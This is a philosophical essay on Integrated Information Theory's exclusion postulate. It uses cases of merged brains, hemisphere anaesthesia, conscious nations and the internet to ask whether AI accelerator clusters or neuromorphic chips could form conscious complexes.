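Blackmon says S's status depends on "mere comparisons" with other things. That is slightly too strong here, because a brain that can react to Christof is causally different from a recording that cannot. But the difference lies entirely outside Christof, and he would never receive a signal that revealed it.

A recording may not be necessary, because silent fibres count towards integrated information as long as they could carry signals. The last fibre needed for a merger could already be in place, but blocked by an anaesthetic halfway between the two men. If the anaesthetic wears off while no impulse is travelling along the fibre, the number of subjects drops from two to one, even though no neuron in either head has received anything new.

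Mørch describes a case in which the decisive change happens much further away. In a grid, each element connects in the same way to a few neighbours, and according to IIT a well-designed grid can gain Φ with every element added. She imagines a grid of ten brains that has far less Φ than any one of them. If engineers keep adding brains, the grid eventually has more Φ than any single brain, perhaps when the trillionth joins. At that moment, every brain in the grid ceases to be a subject, including those so far away that the new brain has not affected them. Tononi told her that with any noise in the connections, adding elements would stop raising Φ beyond some point. She accepts that this might rule out such a grid in practice, but replies that a noiseless one still seems possible in principle, and that a real grid might exceed the Φ of its elements if they had less Φ than a brain.

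The distance is a smaller problem than it seems. Nothing has to travel from the trillionth brain to the others, just as nothing has to cross a large room when a taller newcomer at the far end makes the tallest person there the second tallest. Someone who accepts that consciousness depends on what lies just outside the brain has little reason to object if it depends on something far away.

A small computed example in Cea, Negro and Signorelli (2024), *Only consciousness truly exists?*, shows a complex losing its status in this way. Unit A forms one pair with B and another with C. At first, AB has a φ_s of 0.32 and AC has 0.28, so AB is the complex. When C is switched on and connected to itself, with A and B unaltered, AC rises to 0.30 and AB falls to 0.29, so AB is no longer conscious.

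AB's score also fell, and AB would have stayed ahead if it had kept its original 0.32. C sends signals to A, and the calculation of AB's φ_s treats C as a fixed background condition, so changing C's state changes how A and B can influence each other. A system's Φ is therefore partly extrinsic, even before anyone compares it with another system's Φ. Tononi pointed this out to Mørch.

### The hemisphere that stays awake

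Blackmon thinks a common medical procedure comes close to his thought experiment. Before some epilepsy operations, doctors use the Wada test, in which they anaesthetise one hemisphere and then the other to find out which side supports language and memory. The patient stays awake and tries to name objects. Blackmon quotes a patient's account from an epilepsy forum. The patient noticed nothing different with the right hemisphere asleep, but with the left asleep, every word seemed to be on the tip of the patient's tongue and none would come.

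With the earlier invented scores, 8 for a hemisphere and 10 for a whole brain, the whole brain is the subject before the test. When the left hemisphere can no longer respond, cutting it off would make no difference, so the whole brain's score falls to zero. The right hemisphere, which scores 8, becomes a subject. Once the drug wears off, the whole brain returns to 10 and the right hemisphere stops being a subject, even if its own score has been 8 throughout. Blackmon imagines supporters of IIT explaining this to the right hemisphere while it is awake alone. They would have to tell it that it was not conscious before the test, whatever it seems to remember, and that it will not be conscious once the left hemisphere wakes up.

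Blackmon argues against this from the premise that nobody can notice losing something they never had. The left hemisphere is asleep, so the part of the brain that notices the loss of words must be the right hemisphere, perhaps together with deeper structures. To notice the change, that part must have been conscious earlier, when the whole brain was conscious too. The same reasoning applies to the left hemisphere when the right one sleeps. He concludes that at least two conscious systems overlapped before the test began, each a part of the whole.

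Blackmon finds the same pattern in strokes. The neuroanatomist Jill Bolte Taylor has described trying to call for help during her own stroke. She could picture the business card she needed, but she could not tell the writing from the background on the card in front of her, and she was dismayed at how much she had lost. He infers that the surviving part of her brain had been conscious before the stroke as well.

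The patient's account is weak evidence about what one hemisphere experiences. One anonymous person wrote it after both hemispheres had recovered, so the left hemisphere presumably helped to put into words what happened while it was asleep. The procedure may also not isolate a hemisphere as completely as the argument requires. Doctors usually inject the drug into the carotid artery on one side, which supplies most of that hemisphere but usually little of the visual cortex at the back. If experience depends mainly on the back of the cortex, as Koch and Tononi think, some of the patient's complex on the sleeping side may have stayed active, still joined to the other side through the splenium. The complex would then have lost a large part but still extended across both hemispheres.

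### A complex that contracts and expands

A defender of IIT can accept that the patient noticed the loss but deny that two subjects overlapped. On this reply, which Blackmon calls "follow the survivor", there is one complex at a time, and it contracts into the right hemisphere, expands to the whole brain, contracts into the left hemisphere and expands again. Tononi and Koch already hold that a complex can grow, shrink or shift within a brain, so the reply requires no change to the theory.

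Blackmon's first answer is about memory. If the conscious thing is a region of the brain, the right hemisphere by itself is a different conscious thing from the whole brain. When it seems to remember being able to find words, either the memory is false, because the right hemisphere was not conscious at the time, or it is an accurate memory of what it was like to be something else. So either such memories are systematically false, or one conscious being can know directly what it was like to be another, which many philosophers deny.

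The second option is easier to accept than Blackmon suggests. If the borders of a complex shift from moment to moment, then IIT implies that almost everyone's memory of a minute ago concerns the experience of a slightly different set of neurons. The Wada test makes the difference larger. The right hemisphere's neurons were also part of the earlier subject, and the connections in which they store memories are still there. Blackmon concedes in a footnote that, on his own view, too, a region might remember what it was like for another region to be conscious.

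He also proposes a test. If the surviving region had not been conscious before, it should behave as if it had just woken up with no memories. Some patients notice what they have lost, so he takes the evidence to favour overlap. But IIT does not predict amnesia. According to IIT, there is no subject during dreamless sleep, yet people wake from it remembering the previous day. A new subject with stored memories could notice a loss as well as an old one could, so the patients' reports fit both views.

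Blackmon's second answer is that following the survivor multiplies subjects. During a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply, the border between working and disabled tissue can keep moving, and each new border would create a new subject. A magnetic pulse to the head can disable a patch of visual cortex for milliseconds, and people report being unable to see something during that time. A subject would then appear and vanish within a fraction of a second.

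Blackmon's own view is not the simpler one if simplicity means fewer subjects. Many regions of the brain could survive the loss of some other region, and he infers that each of them is conscious now. He admits that the resulting number is astronomical and that many researchers will find it absurd. His stronger argument for simplicity is that letting conscious subjects overlap gives physically identical hemispheres the same status, so an isolated hemisphere and its duplicate inside a whole brain are either both conscious or both not. He adds that scientists measure the temperature or mass of an object and of its parts without asking which of them really has the property.

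### Three claims that cannot all be true

Mørch argues that almost every theory of consciousness, not just IIT, faces this problem and has to give up one of three claims. Intrinsicality is the claim that a thing's consciousness does not depend on its surroundings, except through causes that change the thing itself. Non-overlap is the claim that conscious systems do not share parts with each other. Reductionism is the claim that consciousness consists of more fundamental properties, such as physical ones.

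She uses the global workspace theory, one of IIT's main rivals, to show the conflict. On this theory, information becomes conscious when a structure in the brain makes it available to many processes at once. Removing one neuron from such a structure would usually leave a slightly smaller structure that does the same job. If doing that job is all there is to consciousness, a brain contains a vast number of overlapping conscious systems. A supporter could say that only the largest workspace is conscious, but whether a workspace is the largest depends on what is attached to it, so consciousness would no longer be intrinsic.

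Two kinds of property would avoid the conflict, but Mørch finds both implausible. A theory could identify consciousness with a workspace of one exact size, but brains differ too much for that to be true. Or it could identify consciousness with the smallest workspace, since whether a workspace is the smallest depends only on what is inside it. But a child presumably becomes more conscious as its brain develops, and the smallest workspace in that brain would not grow.

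IIT, as it stands, gives up intrinsicality. Dropping the exclusion postulate and accepting overlap, as Blackmon recommends, would not be enough to keep it, as the example of A, B and C shows. Φ depends on background conditions as well as on the system, so an outside change could still alter how conscious a system was. Blackmon accepts this and compares Φ to weight. An object's weight changes with the gravity around it, but physicists found a more basic property, mass, that explains its weight in each place. He suggests that IIT's researchers look for a similarly basic property that explains Φ. Nobody has yet identified one, so his proposal does not yet achieve its aim of making consciousness intrinsic.

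Mørch prefers to give up reductionism. If high Φ causes consciousness but does not constitute it, consciousness could be intrinsic even though its cause is not. The usual objection is that physical events, including everything people do, already seem to have sufficient physical causes, so a separate, non-physical consciousness would have no effect on anything.

To avoid this, she turns to Russellian monism, the view that physics describes only what matter does, and that consciousness, or something close to it, is what matter is in itself. Consciousness then has a role because it is what behaves in the ways physics describes. Mørch combines this view with a law of fusion. When particles come together in the right way, their separate tiny experiences blend into one, which replaces them and takes over their role. Under IIT, fusion would occur when a system has the highest Φ.

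Under Mørch's proposal, Christof's experience would fuse with Hans's when the last fibre starts working, so something inside Christof's head would change at that moment after all. No instrument could detect the change, since every neuron would behave the same with or without it. Mørch accepts that it is odd to add fundamental laws that have no physical effects. She thinks this is less of a problem for IIT than for other theories, because IIT already implies that even atoms may have a little consciousness, so its supporters have accepted much of the view. But her proposal makes the remote grid harder to accept. If the arrival of the trillionth brain causes the others to fuse, it acts on them at a distance, whereas without her proposal it would change only a comparison.

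Blackmon replies that this does not help with his version of the problem. Whether Φ makes up consciousness or causes it, S still has no consciousness of its own and S* does, although they are physically identical, so by his test consciousness is not intrinsic.

Blackmon applies his own test correctly, but the test counts a property as intrinsic only if every physical duplicate shares it, so it ignores anything non-physical. If consciousness is something beyond the properties that physics describes, S and S* could be physical duplicates and still differ internally in their consciousness. A philosopher who rejects reductionism would therefore reject the test. Mørch and Blackmon mean different things by "intrinsic", and she can still hold that consciousness is intrinsic in her sense. But Blackmon's result that two physically identical brains can differ in consciousness remains, and many people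 will find that the harder part to accept.

### How supporters of the theory can reply

One reply concerns the word "intrinsic". IIT's first axiom states that experience exists intrinsically, so the objection can seem to expose a contradiction within the theory. Cea and his colleagues expect IIT's supporters to answer that in IIT the word means only existing for oneself, with causes and effects within oneself. They refer to Hendren, Grasso and colleagues (2024), in *IIT Wiki*, a guide from Tononi's research centre. Mørch reads the axiom in the same way. A system can have such causes and effects even when its status as a complex depends on a comparison with its neighbours. This reading removes the contradiction, but S and S* still differ.

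A more radical reply is to deny that S exists. Tononi and Boly (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory*, hold that only conscious entities genuinely exist. Apples, planets and human bodies exist only for something else, as objects of someone's experience or investigation, and a "great divide of being" separates them from complexes. An unconscious part of a complex would exist only in the way an apple does. If S does not exist in its own right inside T, S* has no unconscious twin. The neurons still exist as contributors to T's experience, but they are not a second candidate for having one.

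Fallon and Blackmon anticipated this move and asked what IIT requires for a thing to exist. Tononi requires cause-effect power, which leaves open whether there must be something else for the thing to interact with. If it is enough that a thing would interact under suitable conditions, S exists, since it would affect other things if they were connected to it. If there must actually be something else to interact with, a lone electron in an otherwise empty universe would not exist, and neither would the universe, which has nothing outside it. Fallon and Blackmon suggest that IIT's supporters could avoid this problem by saying that the universe, too, exists only for the conscious beings in it. Tononi and Boly's remarks about planets and stars suggest a similar view.

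Cea and his colleagues raise a related difficulty using the example of A, B and C. According to IIT, C did not genuinely exist when AB was the complex, because C was neither a complex nor part of one. Yet switching C on and connecting it to itself was enough to end AB's existence. They consider the reply that C is made of tiny conscious entities that do exist, such as particles, but argue that a particle without parts cannot have integrated information, since there is nothing to cut.

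Denying that S exists also does little to change the case of Hans and the recording. Christof's cortex would stop existing in its own right when the engineer connected Hans, and exist again when the recording replaced him, even though the neurons in Christof's head did the same things throughout. Whatever was at the other end of the fibres would then determine whether Christof's cortex existed, as well as whether it was conscious.

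## Conversations, nations and the internet

Before their brains were joined, Hans and Christof could already affect each other's neurons by talking. Speech carries influence in both directions, as the bridge would, and Φ does not depend on whether a nerve fibre or a sound wave carries it. If one more fibre could turn two people into one subject, supporters of IIT have to explain why a long conversation does not, and why a country whose citizens talk, trade and vote has no experience of its own.

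Tononi and Koch begin with a thought experiment by the psychologist William James, who imagined twelve men, each thinking hard of one word of a sentence. James concluded that there would be no consciousness of the whole sentence. IIT's integration postulate alone gives the same answer. The men do not affect one another, so dividing the group changes nothing and its Φ is zero, like that of a sand dune. Two people in conversation are a harder case, because each keeps changing the other's state. Tononi and Koch accept that the pair has a Φ above zero, but they expect it to be far below that of the complex in either brain. The exclusion postulate then implies that each person is conscious but the pair is not. They reach the same conclusion about the more than 300 million citizens of the United States.

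This conclusion depends on the exclusion postulate. Under Tononi's 2004 rule, which let complexes overlap, two people talking could have formed a third subject with a faint experience of its own, and a nation could have had one too. Under the exclusion postulate, a group is a subject only if it has more integrated information than its members do. In principle a group could meet that condition, and its members would then no longer be separate subjects.

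### How far talk falls short

Nobody has calculated Φ for two people talking, but cutting off a conversation would probably do far less damage than cutting a brain at its weakest point, which supports Tononi and Koch's expectation. In a tenth of a second, Hans can affect Christof only through small movements of his mouth, face and hands. Christof's senses limit the effect further. Each of his auditory nerves has about 30,000 fibres and each optic nerve about a million, compared with 200 million in the callosum. Most of what these nerves carry has nothing to do with Hans.

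The penalty for noise is also far greater for a large group than for a pair. If each of a hundred brains independently enters its expected next state nine times in ten, all of them will do so only about once in 38,000 times. To equal one member's score, the group would have to lose some 34,000 times as many bits at its weakest cut as that member loses at its own. With 300 million members, the penalty would be vastly larger.

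The calculation has a gap, however, because IIT uses the scale of description that gives the highest Φ. A group might be far more predictable when described in terms of a few simple actions, such as pressing one of two buttons, than in terms of neurons. Mørch's grid of brains also shows that a group with good enough wiring and little noise could gain Φ as it grows. Tononi and Koch can therefore reasonably extend their reasoning from two people to nations as they are, but size alone does not rule out a conscious group.

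A conversation then differs from a bridge of fibres only in degree. The philosopher Christian List used IIT to argue that groups are not conscious, even when they act on purposes of their own. *What it might be like to be a group agent* calls this conclusion too quick, since groups could in principle integrate enough information to be conscious, though their experience would probably be very unlike that of their members. If exclusion holds, however, the members of such a group would have no experience of their own.

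### Horgan's workshop and Schwitzgebel's election

The science journalist John Horgan raised this consequence after a workshop on IIT at New York University in 2015. In Scientific American's *Can Integrated Information Theory Explain Consciousness?*, he imagines the participants communicating so obsessively that the group's Φ exceeds each individual's. The group would then become conscious and the participants zombies. He adds that the same could happen to anything from a besotted couple to the United States.

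Horgan describes the group's consciousness as suppressing that of its members, but under IIT the members would lose consciousness because they no longer had the highest score. Blackmon points out a more important limit of the example. Horgan's participants become unconscious only after they start to behave differently, whereas the two systems in the placement argument go through exactly the same states. A defender of IIT could reply to Horgan that people in such an exchange would be in a very unusual state anyway, so losing consciousness might be less surprising.

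In *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2012) imagines an election with so many ballot measures, organised in the right way, that the electorate integrates more information than any voter's brain. Since the electorate's score either exceeds a voter's or does not, there must be an exact point at which the voters lose consciousness. Adding one voter could end the experience of all the others, although they would behave as before and still report being conscious. Schwitzgebel finds it odd that so much could depend on "the discovery of a single mail-in ballot".

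An ordinary election would not come close to the threshold under the current version of the theory. Suppose a measure passes by a wide margin and the count records only whether it passed. Replacing one ballot with a coin toss would not change the result, so cutting off that voter would make no difference, and the electorate would have a Φ of zero. If the count is exact, the coin toss makes it wrong half the time, and the cut can lose up to one bit per measure, so more measures would help raise Φ. The results would also have to affect each voter in return, because a one-way flow of ballots integrates no information. But Schwitzgebel's argument applies to any organisation that could reach the threshold, not just an electorate, and the last step could be as small as one more link between two offices.

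The election is part of Schwitzgebel's larger argument that a materialist, who holds that consciousness depends only on how matter is organised, should probably accept that the United States is conscious. To weaken the assumption that a conscious being must be in one piece, he imagines squid-like animals whose detached limbs keep thinking together by light signals. He then imagines mammoth-like visitors from another star who attend schools, hold political office and enjoy Shakespeare, but whose heads contain ten million small insects instead of neurons. If such beings are conscious, a materialist needs a reason to deny that a nation is. One possible reason is what Schwitzgebel calls an anti-nesting principle, a rule, such as exclusion, that a conscious thing cannot contain other conscious things.

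He considers Tononi's reasons for the rule weak. Tononi appealed to Occam's razor, the advice not to assume more things than necessary, and argued that it seems absurd for a conversation to create a third mind. But Tononi grants a little consciousness to a photodiode, so he can hardly dismiss a faint group consciousness because it sounds absurd. On Occam's razor, Schwitzgebel asks whether a hydrogen atom is unnecessary once someone has accepted its proton and electron. Tononi and Koch's worry about counting the same difference several times is more specific, and is a reason to be careful when adding up causes. But under the rule, whether the visitors are conscious would depend on how much Φ each insect in their heads had, and it is less clear why a worry about double counting should settle that.

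The last ballot seems odd largely because of the sharp threshold, which some philosophers reject. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn’t Always Be a Determinate Whole Number*, argue that the number of subjects may be indeterminate. They hold that our inability to imagine being 1.34 subjects is no evidence against the possibility. *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons* describes an "ancillary mind" that falls between a group of people communicating and one mind spread over several bodies. Some of what happens in it is neither clearly introspection nor clearly communication. On this view, people could become gradually more closely linked without any single ballot or fibre ending their experience. Supporters of IIT cannot accept this without changing the theory, because in IIT a comparison of scores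 determines which sets are subjects at each moment.

In *The Weirdness of the World*, Schwitzgebel argues that every approach to consciousness conflicts with common sense somewhere, a claim he called "universal bizarreness" in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He therefore does not reject exclusion merely because it has strange consequences. He objects that it replaces one strange result, a conscious nation, with another, a nation whose citizens could all lose consciousness at once. The philosopher Adam Pautz, who attended the New York workshop, took a similar view in *Consciousness and "Crazyism"*, Horgan's collection of replies to his own article. Pautz wrote that a theory may deserve acceptance despite weird predictions if it fits the data and is more elegant than its rivals, as in physics.

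### Putnam's bees and Block's billion radios

Philosophers faced the problem of conscious groups before IIT existed. In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam proposed that to be in pain is to be in a certain functional state, one defined by its causes and effects. A swarm of bees might be organised so as to have such a state, but Putnam did not want to count the swarm as feeling pain. Schwitzgebel reports that Putnam simply added a condition that nothing capable of feeling pain can be divided into parts that are each capable of feeling pain. His only argument for the condition was that it would be absurd for a swarm to feel pain.

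Ned Block's "Troubles with Functionalism" (1978) relied on intuition instead of laying down a rule. Block imagined giving each of a billion people in China a two-way radio so that together they could do the work of the neurons in one brain and control an artificial body for an hour. The whole system would have the functional organisation of a person, but Block doubted that it would have any experience, and he used this doubt to argue against theories like Putnam's.

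Block also objected to Putnam's condition. He described tiny intelligent beings who build spaceships that behave exactly like elementary particles. A visitor to that part of the universe would gradually replace the matter in their body with these ships by eating and breathing. Under Putnam's condition, the visitor could no longer feel pain, though their behaviour and brain chemistry would not have changed. Schwitzgebel adapts the case to IIT by supposing that tiny conscious organisms take over the roles of neurons.

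Exclusion is more flexible than Putnam's condition because it sometimes allows the whole to be conscious instead of its parts. If the brain scored higher than every organism inside it, the person would stay conscious and the organisms would not be conscious. If a single organism scored higher than the brain, it would be conscious, and the brain as a whole would not be. The complex might then shrink to the neurons that the organism had not replaced, so the person would not necessarily become wholly unconscious, as Schwitzgebel supposes they would. If organisms with higher scores had replaced every neuron, however, no subject would extend across the brain.

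Block's nation is a harder case for Tononi and Koch than an ordinary country. φ_s depends on how a system's units affect one another, not on what they are made of. If each citizen reacted to radio signals exactly as one neuron reacts to its inputs, and if the theory allowed whole people to count as units, the network would have the same φ_s as the brain it copied. It would not matter that the radio operators were slow, because the calculation uses whatever time step gives the highest score. A billion people could copy only part of a human brain, which by Tononi and Koch's figures has about 17 billion neurons outside the cerebellum. But if that part scored as high as a typical complex, the nation's φ_s would be close to its citizens', and either could be higher.

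The result might then depend on whose brain the engineers copied, even though the citizens would be doing the same sort of task in either case. If that brain scored slightly lower than each citizen's complex, there would be a billion subjects and no conscious nation. If it scored slightly higher than all of them, the nation would be the only subject, and a billion people would press buttons for an hour without experiencing anything. Afterwards they would remember the hour, as far as their neurons had stored it, and would presumably describe it as dull. No real nation resembles Block's, so Tononi and Koch's claim about the United States may still be correct, but it would not extend to every group of people.

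### Koch's conscious internet

In a 2013 interview with *Wired*, Koch suggested that the internet may already have some experience. He said that it feels like something to be the internet, and that if the internet went down, it would feel like nothing, as in his own dreamless sleep. He estimated that the internet's computers together had about 10,000 times as many transistors as a human brain has synapses. He added that the comparison also depended on integration, since these computers exchange packets of data and are not permanently connected as neurons are.

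The effect on users depends on whether their neurons would be part of the conscious network. An internet consisting only of cables, routers and chips could be conscious while its users remained separate conscious subjects, just as Christof remains one when only a few wires connect his brain to Hans's.

Under exclusion, internet users would lose their separate minds only if a larger set that included their neurons had the highest score. A person at a computer affects the network mainly through their fingers and voice, and the network affects them through a screen and a loudspeaker. Any set containing both a user's whole complex and the network could therefore be cut at these limited connections with little loss. The user's complex would normally score much higher by itself, however many hours a day the user spent online.

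If the internet were conscious, a laptop that formed a small complex while offline would lose that status on joining the larger one. Koch's claim is hard to reconcile with his 2015 paper with Tononi, in which they suspect that even a single computer breaks down into many tiny complexes with low Φ. To be conscious, the internet would need a higher Φ than any of these complexes within it, although there are far fewer connections between computers than inside each one.

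If users connected to the internet through brain implants instead of screens, with enough channels in both directions, it would become a version of Koch's bridge linking many brains. The same condition for merger would then apply. Two users with an especially dense connection might merge with each other while everyone else remained separate.

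## AI accelerators and clusters

An AI accelerator is a chip, such as a GPU, designed for the arithmetic of neural networks. Companies connect thousands of them with fast links to form clusters, and a large AI model usually runs on several chips at once. Under IIT, a cluster is probably a much worse candidate for a merger than Hans and Christof, mainly because of the wiring inside each chip, even though the links between chips work in both directions and carry far more data per second than nerve fibres do.

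### The circuit and the program

A computer could in principle simulate a human brain down to its neurons and synapses. Tononi and Koch think such a simulation would not have the brain's experience. They compare it to a simulation of a giant star, which does not bend space-time around the machine that runs it. On their account, a physical system is conscious because of its real cause-effect power, and a simulated neuron has only simulated power.

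A computer is a physical system, as a brain is, so IIT applies to it directly. An investigator would measure the cause-effect power of its transistors just as for neurons. The program matters only because the machine stores it as a pattern of transistor states. Tononi and Koch assign a Φ of zero to feed-forward networks, but they mean networks of physical units, not simulated ones. IIT therefore doesn't imply that a chatbot is unconscious just because its neural network passes signals only forwards. Simulating a network with feedback on the same accelerator would not give a higher Φ.

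Tononi and Koch suspect that a computer breaks down into many tiny complexes because each element of a digital circuit has few inputs and outputs. A logic gate typically takes two to four inputs, whereas a cortical neuron may take thousands. In a sparsely wired circuit, one can easily find a place where only a few wires connect one region to the next, and a cut there loses little integrated information.

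Very small circuits score higher. One common kind of memory cell contains two inverters, each holding the other in the opposite state. At a fine enough time step, they resemble the two copying units from the first example of integrated information, and cutting either wire between them loses 1 bit. A larger set could replace the cell as the complex only if it scored higher, and a set scores zero if any part of it only sends or only receives signals.

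### A four-gate circuit and the computer that simulates it

Albantakis and colleagues use three small coin counters to illustrate the difference between what a system does and what it is. Each counter has three ON/OFF units, and all three counters give the same outputs for the same inputs. Their internal states also match one to one, but their wiring differs. In one counter, unit A sends signals to B and C but receives none back, so the three units together have zero integrated information and divide into two small complexes.

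Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, including Koch and Tononi, extended the comparison to a basic stored-program computer in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024). Such a computer keeps its instructions in memory and can simulate different circuits. *Only what exists can cause* (Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues, 2022) summarises one case, in which the computer needs 117 gates to simulate a circuit of four logic gates that form a single complex. The computer reproduces the circuit's behaviour exactly, but as a whole it has a φ_s of zero. Only subsets of it, such as memory registers and the clock, have a φ_s above zero.

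According to Tononi and colleagues, the complexes inside the computer would also have the same cause-effect structures whichever circuit it simulated. If this holds for larger machines, a computer simulating Christof's brain would have the same tiny experiences, if they count as experiences, as one simulating a thermostat.

Exact calculations usually stop at fewer than ten units, but the 117-gate computer could be analysed because a score of zero is much easier to establish than a positive one. Finding a single cut that makes no difference to the system is enough. Tononi and colleagues hold that the conclusion does not depend on the size of the computer or of the system it simulates. That is reasonable for bigger machines of the same design, but an accelerator has thousands of arithmetic units working in parallel with memory close to each, so the result is only indirect evidence about accelerators.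 *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) is similarly cautious, concluding that a physical computer would "likely" not form one causal entity, whatever software it ran.

### Single ticks and longer steps

The answer also depends on the scale at which an investigator describes the computer. Tononi and Koch suspect that integrated information in digital circuits peaks at the time step of the clock, the signal that moves the whole chip from one state to the next, perhaps a billion times a second. For the cortex they expect a step of about a hundred milliseconds, but they give no calculation for either.

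Noise is one reason the best scale might differ. Suppose a system has five units that are all supposed to turn ON at the next step. An investigator can describe them one by one or treat the group as a single unit that is ON when most of them are. The second description is more reliable but less detailed. The formula for cause-effect power gives the following scores.

| How often each unit does what it should | Five units described separately | One unit that follows the majority |
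|---|---|---|
| 9 times in 10 | 2.50 bits | 0.98 bits |
| 6 times in 10 | 0.10 bits | 0.31 bits |

The detailed description scores higher than the coarse one when units are reliable, but lower when they are noisy. The scores leave out the cuts, so they don't determine which scale has the highest φ_s. Still, logic gates almost never fail, whereas a neuron's firing in any one millisecond is hard to predict. It is therefore plausible that a chip is best described in single gates and single ticks, and a cortex in longer steps and perhaps groups of cells.

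Someone who thinks software can be conscious could use this freedom of scale to argue that simulated neurons might be the units. If an investigator changed the number in memory that stands for one simulated neuron's voltage, the numbers for its neighbours would change thousands of ticks later. At a coarse enough scale, the simulated neurons seem to affect one another just as real ones do.

Tononi and colleagues answer this by allowing large units only if each one is itself integrated. Take a voltage stored as a 32-bit number. If none of the 32 memory cells affects another, cutting them apart makes no difference, so the set cannot count as one unit. A real neuron is different because its parts constantly act on each other. The same rule prevents anyone from treating a whole accelerator as one unit and asking how strongly it affects the next. If the chip as a whole scores zero for integration,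 it is not a unit at any scale. Much of IIT's conclusion about computers therefore depends on this technical requirement, which someone who doubts the conclusion may well question.

### A fast link compared with the callosum

A rough comparison with invented but generous figures shows how little the speed of a link matters. In this example, a link between two accelerators carries 1 terabyte per second, counting both directions, which is about the right order of magnitude for the fastest links. The chips run at a billion cycles per second. For the callosum, the example uses Tononi and Koch's 200 million fibres and assumes that each could carry an impulse or stay silent in every millisecond. This is an upper limit, since real fibres fire much less often. At IIT's preferred scale for the cortex, each fibre counts as one bit per step.

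| | Callosum | Link between accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Bits per second | at most 200 billion | 8,000 billion |
| Length of one step | 100 milliseconds | 1 nanosecond |
| Bits per step | 200 million | 8,000 |

The link carries at least forty times as much per second as the corpus callosum. If each callosal fibre fired ten times a second and each impulse carried one bit, the link would carry 4,000 times as much. But φ_s concerns a single step, and in one step the callosum carries 25,000 times as much as the link.

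Even 8,000 bits per tick overstates the link's influence. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, and electrical signals are slower, so a transistor on one chip has no direct influence on a transistor a metre away within a single tick. To connect them, a candidate system would have to include the circuits and wires in between, which pass the signal along in stages.

The cut that does the least damage to a pair of linked accelerators probably lies inside one of the chips. A faster link would not make that cut more damaging, so it probably would not merge the chips, just as more fibres between two people's right hemispheres could not bring in their left hemispheres. The condition for two networks can seem to predict a merger, because a chip made of many tiny complexes has a score of zero or close to it as a whole, and cutting a link that carries 8,000 bits per tick looks far more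 damaging than that. But this reasoning assumes that the link is the pair's weakest point.

But a link can complete a loop. Suppose signals run only from left to right on one chip and only from right to left on the other. Each chip scores zero, but once links join them at both ends, signals can go all the way round. Albantakis and colleagues' ring of six copying units shows that a simple loop can be integrated. So a complex could in principle span two accelerators without either being a subject first. It would have to leave out every circuit that only sends or only receives, and outscore each register and memory cell it included. The narrowest part of the loop would limit its score. Perhaps the likeliest candidates are small circuits at the two ends of a link that exchange signals confirming that data has arrived. Such a complex would occupy a tiny part of both chips and have no special connection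 to the AI model running on them.

### Hardware that could merge

IIT does not require neurons for consciousness. *What we are is more than what we do* accepts that a silicon brain would be conscious as people are if it met all of IIT's postulates and had a causal structure much like a natural brain's. Neuromorphic engineering, which builds circuits modelled on nerve cells, is the obvious place to look for such hardware.

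But some chips called neuromorphic use one digital circuit to update hundreds of simulated neurons in turn, and they send each impulse as a small packet of data over a shared network. Under IIT, these chips have the same problem as a simulation on a standard computer, since the simulated neurons are numbers in memory. Tononi and colleagues leave *fully* neuromorphic computers and quantum computers out of their conclusion about digital machines. In a fully neuromorphic chip, each artificial neuron would be a separate physical circuit with many wires running in and out, and many of the signals it sent would come back to it through other neurons.

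The condition for merger would be the same for two such chips as for two brains. Engineers would find this condition hard to meet with ordinary chips, which have far fewer connections leaving them than running across them. They could do better by stacking the chips and joining them with many short, closely spaced vertical wires, or by making both networks on a single slice of silicon, where there need be no boundary between them. Short wires would also solve the problem of delay.

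Exclusion would have the same odd consequences for a cluster like this as for brains. Plugging in one more cable could replace eight subjects with one, and unplugging it could bring back eight.

### Clusters without the exclusion rule

If IIT dropped exclusion and kept its other postulates, a neuromorphic chip would not lose its experience on joining a cluster. Every integrated set would be conscious, and larger sets would exist alongside the smaller ones they contain. Two linked chips would give at least three subjects, one for each chip and one for the pair. Eight chips would give 255 subjects made of whole chips if every group of one or more were integrated, plus a huge number made of parts of chips.

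Dropping exclusion would matter less for ordinary accelerators. The integration postulate alone gives the 117-gate computer its score of zero, and a set that scores zero would have no experience even if conscious sets could overlap. Without exclusion, faint subjects of various sizes could exist wherever a few gates acted on one another in both directions, but the cluster would not become one mind. Under IIT, whether an AI system running on conventional chips is conscious therefore depends very little on exclusion, the rule that makes Hans and Christof disappear.

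Without exclusion, subjects could also share experiences. Schwitzgebel considers this for machines in *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness*, without relying on IIT. A future AI system might have several partly overlapping workspaces, the structures that global workspace theory takes to make information conscious. For example, a robot might send information about walking to one area and information about speech to another. If the areas had only a limited connection, the robot's experience might be only partly unified, as philosophers have suggested for split-brain patients and the Hogan twins. If they had no connection, the robot might have two separate subjects. A cluster would suit such designs, since engineers can decide which chips exchange which data and change the arrangement with software.

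### The functionalist objection

Functionalists hold that a system is conscious because of what its states do, regardless of its physical parts. If they are right, IIT is wrong to assess consciousness at the level of transistors. They can accept that a simulated star doesn't bend space-time while denying that consciousness is like gravity. A simulated calculator really adds numbers, and functionalists think having an experience is more like adding than like having mass. The star comparison illustrates Tononi and Koch's view but gives functionalists little reason to accept it.

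The philosopher David Chalmers argued for the functionalist side with a thought experiment in *The Conscious Mind* (1996). Surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every input exactly as the original neurons did, so the person's behaviour never changes. If the final system of chips has no experience, the person's experience must have either faded along the way, while they went on sincerely describing bright colours, or vanished at a single replacement. Chalmers found both results implausible.

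Under IIT, the outcome depends on how the surgeons replace the neurons. If each chip replaces one neuron, with the same direct connections and the same reliability, the causes and effects within the brain stay the same, and so does the experience. If one central computer instead simulates the replaced neurons, receiving and returning their signals by radio, they probably stop belonging to the complex. Christof's complex would then shrink as the operation went on, though he would still report a full visual field. Supporters of IIT already accept something similar for the speaking half of a split brain. The conclusion is harder to accept in the gradual operation because Christof's behaviour stays normal throughout.

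*Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) describes two digital circuits that could run a simple tollbooth, one with feedback and one without. Both use three bits, and every internal state of one corresponds to exactly one state of the other. IIT assigns the circuit without feedback a Φ of zero. The paper presents the pair as evidence of an inconsistency in IIT, because IIT implies different things about the experience of two machines that do the same thing in matching steps.

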